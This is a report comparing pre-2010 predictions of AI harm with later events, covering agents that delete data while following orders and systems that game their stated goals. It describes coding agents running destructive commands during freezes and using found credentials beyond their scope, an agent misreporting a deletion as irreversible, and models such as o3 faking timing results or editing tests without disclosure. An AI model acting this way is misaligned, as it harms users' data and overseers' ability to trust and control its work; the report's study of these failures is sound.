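# AI threats imagined before deep learning, and which of them came true

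## Whose predictions these were and how they are judged

People have worried about harm from thinking machines for about as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". By about 2012, when neural networks became the main approach to artificial intelligence (AI) research, futurists, novelists and security researchers had written extensively about how intelligent software might hurt its owners, bystanders or humanity as a whole. Some of the harms they described have since happened, though not always for the reasons they gave.

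Their writing has to be specific before it can be compared with events. A harm pathway is a chain of steps from a cause, through what the software can do and reach, to a harm. "Computers will turn on us" is too vague to check, but one can separately test each step in "A program with orders to free disk space deletes the only copy of a thesis, because deleting it satisfies the order." A threat model is an account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. Security engineers write threat models for their products, and many of the old essays and novels contain one, whether or not the author would have used the term.

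### Three bodies of writing

The futurists wrote essays about where technology was heading. I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" for the same idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the problem in the 2000s. According to a history of AI safety research in the magazine Asterisk, these discussions took place largely in overlapping circles of futurists, Extropians and transhumanists, people who hoped to extend human life and ability through technology.

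Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. So if ten futurists agreed in 1999, they may represent only two or three independent opinions.

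The novelists include Isaac Asimov, who gave his robots three laws and wrote stories about how the laws go wrong; John Brunner, who wrote in 1975 about a self-spreading "tapeworm" program in a national computer network; and Vinge, mentioned earlier. Engineers read their work, and in *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to make a working program obey Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

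Security research was the most practical of the three. Fred Cohen ran experiments with computer viruses in the 1980s, and in 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out how a virus could hold a victim's files to ransom. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, fit best in this group because they worried about the kind of software they had built themselves.

The period ends around 2010 because the technology changed around then. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation was used to train more than a hundred milestone systems. The amount doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly the pace at which chips improved, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The early figure rests on only 19 systems, and the data show no clean break, since moving the start of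 the new era to 2012 barely changes the result. Still, people writing in 2015 could see neural networks working, whereas those writing in 2005 had seen only the slower growth.

### From goals and planners to models and tools

Most of these writers had in mind what Asterisk describes as the late-twentieth-century idea of AI, a mechanical system that people design by writing code. Turing, for instance, thought of a decision rule for choosing actions and a process for replacing it with better and better rules.

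*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the clearest picture of such a machine, because it describes a working program. "Softbot", short for software robot, was the 1990s word for a software agent that acts inside computer systems. The Internet Softbot could use e-mail, file transfer and the directories of the early internet. A user who wanted to send the budget memos to someone called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University filled in a form, which the program turned into a formula in logic. The formula required that every document with the subject "budget" that did not contain the word "draft" reach a certain person. To identify this person, the program ran a command that listed every Mitchell at the university, and asked the user to choose if there were several.

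The planner then searched a library of action descriptions, each stating what had to be true before the action and what would be true after it. One directory service, for example, needed a person's name plus a city or an institution, and returned an account name and a machine. If the institution was missing, finding it became a subgoal, which the planner might meet by using a bibliographic database. If one route failed, the planner backed up and tried another. Etzioni and Weld could cite mathematical guarantees for planners of this type. Under certain explicit assumptions, the planner finds a plan if one exists, and any plan it produces achieves the goal.

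Weld and Etzioni worried about the planning itself. Many plans can reach the same goal with very different side effects, and a guarantee of success covers only the goal. They proposed more logic as a remedy, in the form of constraints that the planner would check before adding an action to a plan. They worked this out for a simplified world in which the agent knows the starting situation completely, only the agent changes anything, and every action has a predictable effect.

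Today's systems are built differently. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, and a further round rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The trained model contains no line of code that states a goal. An agent now means a language model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, acting in a loop to finish a task. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the output is added to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. A user can now type the request about Mitchell's memos as a plain English sentence, but gets nothing like the old guarantee.

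The change in how AI systems are built created some weaknesses and changed where others arise. A model receives both its user's orders and the documents it reads as text, so an outsider can try prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads that the agent then obeys as an instruction. A budget memo could not rewrite the softbot's formula. Training by reward leads to reward hacking, which means earning a good score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The early writers described the same problem as a badly worded goal, but in reward hacking the score shapes the system during training, before anyone uses it.

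Two older ideas carry over with less change. An instrumental drive is a subgoal, such as staying switched on, that helps with almost any final goal. The argument for expecting such drives assumed a system that plans, and only evidence can settle whether it holds for a system that learned from human text. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Researchers test agents in sandboxes, much as the early writers imagined people locking up a dangerous machine.

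### Two verdicts and a third question

Each pathway gets an extent verdict, which states how far it has come true: not seen, seen only in tests, has happened, or happens repeatedly. The scale partly follows the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which separates actual harms ("AI incidents") from potential dangers ("AI hazards"). It adds a level for laboratory tests because much of the evidence on agents comes from experiments that hurt nobody outside them. "Not seen" means only that nobody has publicly documented a case. The evidence comes from company disclosures, press and government reports, published experiments and, more recently, a registry of agent incidents, all of which have gaps.

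The route verdict records whether the harm came about as described, partly as described, or by another route. "Partly as described" applies only if the central step took place, meaning the step that explains why the software did the harmful thing. Without that step, the harm counts as having come by another route, even if the outcome resembles the one predicted.

Judging a prediction also depends on whether a human directed the harm or the software acted unprompted, meaning that nobody asked for the harmful act, even if somebody asked for the task. Futurists mostly imagined machines acting on their own, while security researchers mostly assumed a criminal would be directing the software. Harm directed by a criminal can therefore support the security researchers' predictions without supporting the futurists'.

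For example, suppose that in a 1998 magazine story, a man tells his booking program to get him onto a full flight. The program works out that cancelling another passenger's booking will free a seat. It steals an airline clerk's password and cancels forty bookings to be safe, and forty families miss their holidays. Then suppose that in 2026 a customer makes the same request to a travel company's AI agent, which finds a cancellation command among its tools and cancels strangers' bookings until a seat opens up.

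The verdict on extent is "has happened", because real passengers lost their seats, though only on one occasion. The verdict on route is "partly as described". The central step matches, since in both versions the software harmed other people to carry out a harmless order. But the agent did not steal anything, because the company had already given it the power to cancel. This difference matters in practice, since better password security would not have helped the passengers. On the third question, the software acted unprompted, because the customer wanted a seat and never asked for cancellations.

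The marks would change if the agent had cancelled the bookings because a rival company had planted instructions to do so on a web page. The passengers would be just as stranded, but the story's explanation would no longer fit, because the harm would have come about in a different way, directed by a human.

### The trouble with marking old predictions

It is easy to credit old predictions with more than they said. Some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with foreseeing Bitcoin. Dan Luu, a software engineer who audited a list of well-known futurists in 2022, checked the interview behind this claim. Fuller had talked about an accounting system in which wealth is really energy and so can never be lost, because energy is conserved. A reader would connect this to Bitcoin only if they already knew that Bitcoin exists and that producing it uses electricity.

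Loose wording can also change how a prediction is scored. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. Scorers nonetheless marked the prediction wrong in the data behind Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, and his readers promptly objected. Heinlein was right if space travel means a person in orbit, but wrong if it means something an ordinary traveller can buy a ticket for.

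People also tend to remember only the predictions that came true. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can seem good at predicting if nobody asks about the other 480. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 correct and 12 nearly correct predictions out of 147. Luu took the list that one such admirer had cited, graded the entries as written, and passed 4 of the 59 that were definite enough to grade, or 7%.

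The only safe way to judge a prediction is by the author's own text, read in context, because selective memory can improve a reputation and misquotation can damage it. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", and people have mocked the line ever since. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had repeatedly denied saying it, and that the article contained many other errors, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing.

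In 2022, Karnofsky and Luu reached nearly opposite conclusions about futurists, which showed how much the scoring rules matter. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He had a research firm, Arb Research, collect predictions from the non-fiction of Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, and he examined those looking at least thirty years ahead. He left unclear cases out of his percentages. Luu objected that near misses should count as misses. The table applies three scoring rules to Karnofsky's counts.

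| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, unclear cases left out | Hit rate, unclear cases as misses | Hit rate, unclear cases as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

The middle rule is a little harsher than Luu's own, because he would drop the truly ambiguous cases and count only near misses as wrong, but the data don't separate the two. The treatment of unclear cases changes scores most when there are few predictions. On his hardest dated predictions about technology, Asimov scores 83% if unclear cases are ignored and 50% if they are counted as wrong.

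Asimov scores above Kurzweil's 7% whichever column is used, and Luu concedes that the three novelists did better than the futurists on his list. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. Arb's scorers gave a mark for a statement that something "may well" happen, but Luu would not grade it because nothing could prove it false.

The two also disagreed about a single set of ratings. Volunteers had graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, compared several rules for deciding which predictions count as true based on those grades. Three count as true if the average grade must be below 1.5, six if the median must be 1, eight if the average must be below 2, and fourteen if the most common grade must be 1. The share counted as true therefore ranges from 3%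 to 13%, depending on the rule. One prediction, about cochlear implants, had 1 as its most common grade but an average near 2.5, apparently because the graders interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently.

Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine", and his verdict is reasonable for the question he asked. Luu's point about mechanisms is more useful for judging harm pathways. He notes that his grading was generous in giving futurists credit when an event came about through a different mechanism from the one they had named. Someone building a defence needs the right mechanism, so this report judges the predicted route separately and strictly. It judges dates more leniently, because a warning that comes ten years early is still useful. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* observes that a forecast made in 1960 for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is wrong in a very different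 way from one made for 1965 that has still not come true.

### How the nine cases were chosen

This report covers influential texts that name a mechanism. Nine pathways qualify: agents that destroy data while following orders, machines that meet a stated goal but miss its purpose, machines that protect themselves and gather resources, confined AI that escapes, programs that spread and extort, bots that pass for people, AI that orders the parts for a weapon of mass destruction, a small project that overtakes everyone else by improving itself, and computers in command of weapons. The selection deliberately includes famous predictions that failed, because listing only those that came true would mislead in the same way as Kurzweil's 86% accuracy figure.

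The nine cases were picked by hand, so the share that came true does not measure how often futurists are right in general. Novelists should also be judged more leniently, because they do not claim that their stories will come true. A novelist has not made a mistake when the mechanism in a story fails to appear, and Karnofsky had good reason to leave fiction out of his data entirely. Reading old texts cannot uncover the harms that nobody thought of. The only way to find those is to start from today's harms and search backwards for anyone who foresaw them.

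## Software agents that destroy data while following orders

Weld and Etzioni imagined a softbot with orders to bring disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of papers, without first copying them to tape. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, some tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Both machines carried out their orders, but their owners never said that they also wanted the papers kept and the road left usable.

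The harm here is an unwanted side effect of pursuing a goal. The softbot's goal was sensible, unlike in reward hacking, where the goal itself is misspecified.

### Two constraints and four repairs

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a full ranking of possible outcomes, so that it could weigh a lost paper against a full disk. They decided against it because the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Instead, they gave the planner a short list of conditions to protect, with two levels of protection.

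The stronger constraint is *dont-disturb*. Write C for a condition, W₀ for the world before the plan starts and Wⱼ for the world after its j-th action. C may contain a variable such as f, for "any file", and θ stands for one way of filling it in, for example with paper.tex. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition holds in that world, so a condition that held at the start must still hold after every step. The agent does not have to repair a condition that was already broken. If a constraint stops others from reading the files of a user called Gore, and one file is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. This keeps the constraints from contradicting each other, since an agent can always satisfy all of them by changing nothing.

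The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only to the world at the end of the plan, Wₙ. With G for the user's goal, it requires that:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

An agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, provided it compresses them again afterwards. It doesn't have to restore a condition that its goal requires to be false.

The user's order ranks between the two. If the softbot can free space only by deleting unarchived papers, dont-disturb takes priority and the softbot should refuse the order. If it can do the job only by leaving one file uncompressed, it should still carry out the order.

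Suppose the constraint is dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), where ∨ means "or". Every file must either be on tape or still exist. The planner considers adding `rm paper.tex`, the Unix command that deletes the file. Its effect is that paper.tex stops being a file, which breaks the constraint exactly when there is no copy on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

1. Disavow. If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and can stay in the plan. That fails here, because paper.tex exists.
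2. Confront. Some actions have a given effect only under a certain condition, and the planner can arrange for that condition to be false. `rm` deletes the file regardless, so this fails too.
3. Evade. The planner can make the other half of the constraint true. It adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape, and then deletes the file.
4. Refuse. The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space.

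The check takes little computation, but it works only if somebody has written the constraint down and the planner's description of each command is accurate. Weld and Etzioni made simplifying assumptions that guarantee accurate descriptions, and they named relaxing those assumptions as their most important open problem.

### Four deletions

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs applications. He was using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. In July 2025 the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code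 without permission, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. SFist (2025) reported that Replit restored the database from a backup and began automatically separating customers' development and production databases.

Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, described a more complicated accident in February 2026. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building duplicates. He stopped it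 and told the agent to distinguish the new resources from the production ones so that it could delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was deleting, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed all the infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, his course platform. Then the agent ran `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". The command deleted the platform's network and servers, the database holding two and a half years of student work, and the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

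The same month, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, mistakenly deleted emails belonging to a Meta director who works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) mention the deletion in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, but only in a single clause that doesn't explain which step went wrong.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was working in the code editor Cursor on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage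 volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too. PocketOS restarted from a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface to delay deletions. It also notes that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

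### The less famous cases

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destruction. After labelling 100 reports by hand, they had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents of confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

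Deletion made up 39% of the cases, overwriting 44% and leaked secrets 17%. About 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable. Both sets of figures cover all 207 incidents and attacks, except those where the reports left the answer unclear, so they only approximate the figures for the 158. They also don't measure how often agents fail, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

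The model's own behaviour was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. One report can have several causes.

| What the model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted to archive |
| Went beyond the task's scope | 50 | Deleted all the project's code, on a request to delete only files it had created |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Skipped checking the user's rules |
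| Lost an instruction | 28 | Continued after the program had shortened a long session and dropped the rule |
| Misused a tool | 27 | Deleted the user's home directory while trying to delete a file named "~" |
| Obeyed a prompt injection | 21 | Leaked secrets on the orders of a web page |

Exceeding the scope of a task is the failure most like the softbot's, although in the example given the user had stated the limit. Ignoring or losing instructions has no counterpart in the 1994 design, because a planner's constraints stay in force however long the session runs.

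A second collection suggests a similar pattern. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues. Of these failures, 170 involved data loss, and broken constraints were among the most common types. In one case, a developer told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. Both collections draw heavily on GitHub, so they may share some cases.

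### What happens when somebody states the rule

If unstated constraints cause the damage, stating them should prevent it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Each agent worked through 128 harmless maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. A typical request was to delete stale experiment files, without specifying whose files the agent could remove.

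The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of these broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of the agents' tools. The researchers then repeated all 384 runs after adding a statement to each request that named the permitted environment, the owner and usually the software component. The agents had made out-of-scope changes in 91 of the original runs, but they proposed none in the reruns.

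This is strong evidence that a missing rule alone can cause the damage, but weaker evidence that users can supply the rule. The test tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers took the added statements from the answer key. A real user has to guess in advance which limit will matter, as did anyone writing dont-disturb constraints in 1994.

How much a stated limit helps also depends on the tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request contained a paragraph about scope. In one scenario, a folder due for tidying held the only copy of a company's production credentials. Removing the paragraph raised the share of Claude Code runs that went out of scope from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with another. When the researchers varied four other features of the scenarios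 at the same time, the first model's 17.1-point gap shrank to 2.6 points.

They also found that the program running the model mattered more than the model. *SNARE*, a larger follow-up by much the same team (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the same but ranked the programs differently. OpenHands, one of these programs, had the lowest rates in the first study and the highest in *SNARE*, which also counted any unrequested new or missing file. In *SNARE*, 19.5% of 10,000 harmless runs went out of scope, but the method deliberately sought scenarios that provoke this, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use.

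Kaya and colleagues came close to re-enacting the original story. In one task, they told an agent that disk usage on a database was at 95% and that it should reduce it now, "whatever is taking the most room". The agents ran on small models that fit on a laptop. In roughly 320 trials with default permissions, they destroyed protected rows in the backup copy of the orders table 72 times and in the audit log 53 times. Weld and Etzioni had wanted the softbot to make just such a backup before deleting anything. However, the wording of the order came close to inviting these deletions.

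### Rules that the agents already had

The experiments support the 1994 mechanism better than the famous incidents do, because an unstated constraint cannot explain either incident. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and PocketOS's agent had a standing instruction not to run destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval.

In the 1994 planner, a constraint is part of the procedure that builds plans, so the planner never produces a plan that visibly breaks it. For a language model, the same rule is one line of text among thousands, which makes some outputs less likely without excluding any. Adding a second model as a checker does not fully solve this. Yang and colleagues found that Codex's checker, with the limits now spelled out, rated 30 actions low on authorization and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it nearly always mentioned that the action was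 small or reversible, in effect treating a dont-disturb constraint as a preference.

Other deletions came from a mistaken belief about what a command would do. `terraform destroy` would have been fairly safe with the state file that Grigorev thought was in place. The agent at PocketOS later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, but this one fits the events. The softbot's planner would have had the same trouble, because it would have checked the effects listed in its library and allowed the command.

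The Replit case fits the 1994 story least well. The softbot in that story deletes files to carry out an order, but no order called for the deletion at Replit, which happened during a freeze.

### Whether permissions and backups were at fault

Many engineers would say that the fault lies less with the agents than with whoever gave them the power to do this. Grigorev largely agrees. He wrote that "this incident was my fault", and to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month he had overruled the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate. The PocketOS token was meant for managing web domains but gave access to everything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible", and The Stack noted that the product's documentation already described the rollback that Lemkin believed he did not have. Zhong and colleagues blame the model less often than the harness,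 the software that executes the model's commands, which they blame in 218 of their 290 reports.

Kaya and colleagues tested both remedies. They first ran a script of typical mistakes, without AI, on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup setup restored every protected row that was lost. Restricting permissions helped less. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, agents permanently lost original records in 21 of 432 trials with full permissions and in the same number with restricted ones, because the restrictions still allowed them to delete rows. In the disk-space task, the agent deleted rows from a table in 6 of 36 trials after PostgreSQL blocked it from dropping or emptying the table. The researchers had also planted an administrator's password in the data. Agents came across it in 106 restricted trials and, in a close parallel to the PocketOS incident, used it in 24, mostly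 to make a change that the task required but their own account could not make.

Tighter control also takes more of the user's attention. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let actions go through without review. Some users do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of approval requests in a session.

The engineers are right about the size of the damage, and backups are the obvious thing to fix first. But permissions only limit how much a bad action can destroy, and don't explain why an agent with a credential problem deleted a storage volume. Backups are also consistent with the 1994 account, in which the planner evades by copying paper.tex to tape.

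As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. This is closer to Weld and Etzioni's design than any instruction in a prompt is. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

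### Verdicts

On extent, this pathway happens repeatedly. The four named cases would be enough, and the two collections of reports contain many more.

The threat came about partly in the way Weld and Etzioni described. Agents with harmless orders destroyed data while carrying them out, which was the central step in their account. They also identified a real cause, because the experiments show that leaving a limit unstated is enough to produce out-of-scope deletions. They did not foresee software that could be given a rule and still break it. Except in the reports that involve prompt injection, nobody had asked for the deletions.

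## Machines that meet the stated goal and miss its purpose

Weld and Etzioni's softbot had a sensible goal, but an older worry is that the goal itself will be wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a machine that learns from war games how to fight a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener advised people to check, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is the one they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

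The best-known version is the paperclip maker that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The well-meaning team that builds the machine makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine, which is far more intelligent than they are, resists any attempt to change the goal. The factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets too many appears in popular retellings, not in Bostrom's text.

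### The quarrel over smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognizer into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) questioned this proposal in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asking whether the recognizer would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a powerful enough machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

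Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected to a draft of the chapter that the scenario needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

Part of Yudkowsky's response was that many different concepts fit any set of training photographs, and the photographs don't show which one the trainer meant. *Magical Categories*, his 2008 essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a story that he warns may be untrue. The US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days. Hibbard's recognizer would likewise see no microscopic smileys in training, and by the time the machine could make them, it would be too powerful to correct.

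He also argued that the machine's intelligence would not fix the plan. In an e-mail to Hibbard and several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that an AI does not get to review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code". On this view, a superintelligent machine could know that Hibbard did not mean smileys, but knowing this would not change what it was rewarded for. *Magical Categories* argues that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

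The prediction therefore contains two claims that can come true separately. The first is that a machine will fail to understand what people mean. The second is that it will understand well enough and still pursue something else. Wiener leaned towards misunderstanding, since he blamed incomplete communication between people and machines. Bostrom's paperclip example involves only a wrong goal, and he even expected that a superintelligence could help its makers find "the real intention of our request". Yudkowsky argued for both claims, which later caused a long dispute.

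### A bottle factory in numbers

The wrong-target claim has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a machine can choose among many actions x. The true objective U(x) is how much people value the result, and the proxy R(x) is a score that the machine can measure. Designers cannot write down U, so they pick an R that rises and falls with it in familiar cases. The machine then chooses the action x* with the highest R, and people lose

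max U(x) − U(x*)

compared with the best they could have had. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking in the same terms, as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory with a program that maximizes production. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. The plant can make up to 4,000 bottles a day, at a cost of $0.40 each. Customers buy up to 1,000 a day at $1 each, and unsold bottles are worthless. If the plant makes x bottles a day, the proxy is the number of bottles made, R(x) = x, and the true objective is the day's profit in dollars, U(x) = min(x, 1000) − 0.4x.

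| Bottles made (proxy) | Bottles sold | Profit (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $600 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | $400 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | $0 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | −$600 |

Up to 1,000 bottles, profit rises with output, so a manager would have good reason to trust the proxy. Beyond that, each extra bottle raises the score but loses 40 cents, so the highest possible score brings the worst result in the table. In an older plant that could make only 900 bottles, the mistake would never have shown, and the same program would begin losing money only after the owner bought better machinery. Yudkowsky expected the same of Hibbard's AI, which would seem to work while it was weak because it could then get smiles only by pleasing people.

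A program that chooses by R will make 4,000 bottles even if it understands accounting well enough to explain exactly why this will bankrupt the owner.

### Models that go after the score

Researchers have since put language models in much the same position. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, mostly concerns its tests of OpenAI's o3 model on programming and research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. It also disabled the function that the scorer needed to measure running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

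After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, although on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR contrasts this with an earlier program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented. The claim that such failures come from misunderstanding fits that program but mostly does not fit o3.

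Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built the gap between proxy and purpose into the data. In one of their three tasks, an agent has to predict a number y for each row of a table. The rows come from "entities", such as users or devices, and the number follows the rule

y = β·x + bₑ + noise

Here x is a list of 50 measured features, β is a list of weights that the agent can learn, and bₑ is an amount specific to entity e that can't be inferred from the features. The intended solution is to learn β. The shortcut is to look up the entity's average y in the training data, which also captures bₑ. This improves the public test score because the same entities appear in that test, but it doesn't help on a hidden test that contains only new entities.

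Language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents and three tasks as reward hacking, including 82.5% of runs on the entity task. Half the runs included a rule warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Where the judges agreed that an agent had cheated, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of cases.

The figure for runs without the warning is weak evidence of misconduct. The instructions called for the lowest possible error and did not forbid looking up entities. The judges also counted gains from ordinary tuning if those gains disappeared on the hidden data. But the bottle factory's program broke no rule either, and these runs show agents pursuing a proxy at the expense of its purpose. The 54.0% figure matters more for the wrong-target claim, because those agents had read a rule describing the problem.

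Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no program that followed the specification could pass all five. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task counted as accepted when all the tests passed. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%, by editing the tests or writing an exception for the faulty one. The other two, both Claude models, never cheated. The reasoning of the three that cheated showed that they had noticed the conflict in 95% of episodes, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27%. When Ozer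 and Nti had earlier asked GPT-5.6 about hypothetical dilemmas, it never chose a shortcut.

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority over the tests. Cheating stopped completely across 280 episodes with seven models. Much of the original cheating may therefore have been a way of resolving contradictory instructions, though the agents still should have mentioned the contradiction. It is less clear why one sentence worked so well here when METR's and Prasad's warnings did so little. One likely reason is that checking a palindrome is easy, so an agent lost nothing by being honest once the specification took priority, whereas in *BAITBENCH* honesty always lowered its score.

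### How often it happens, and where it comes from

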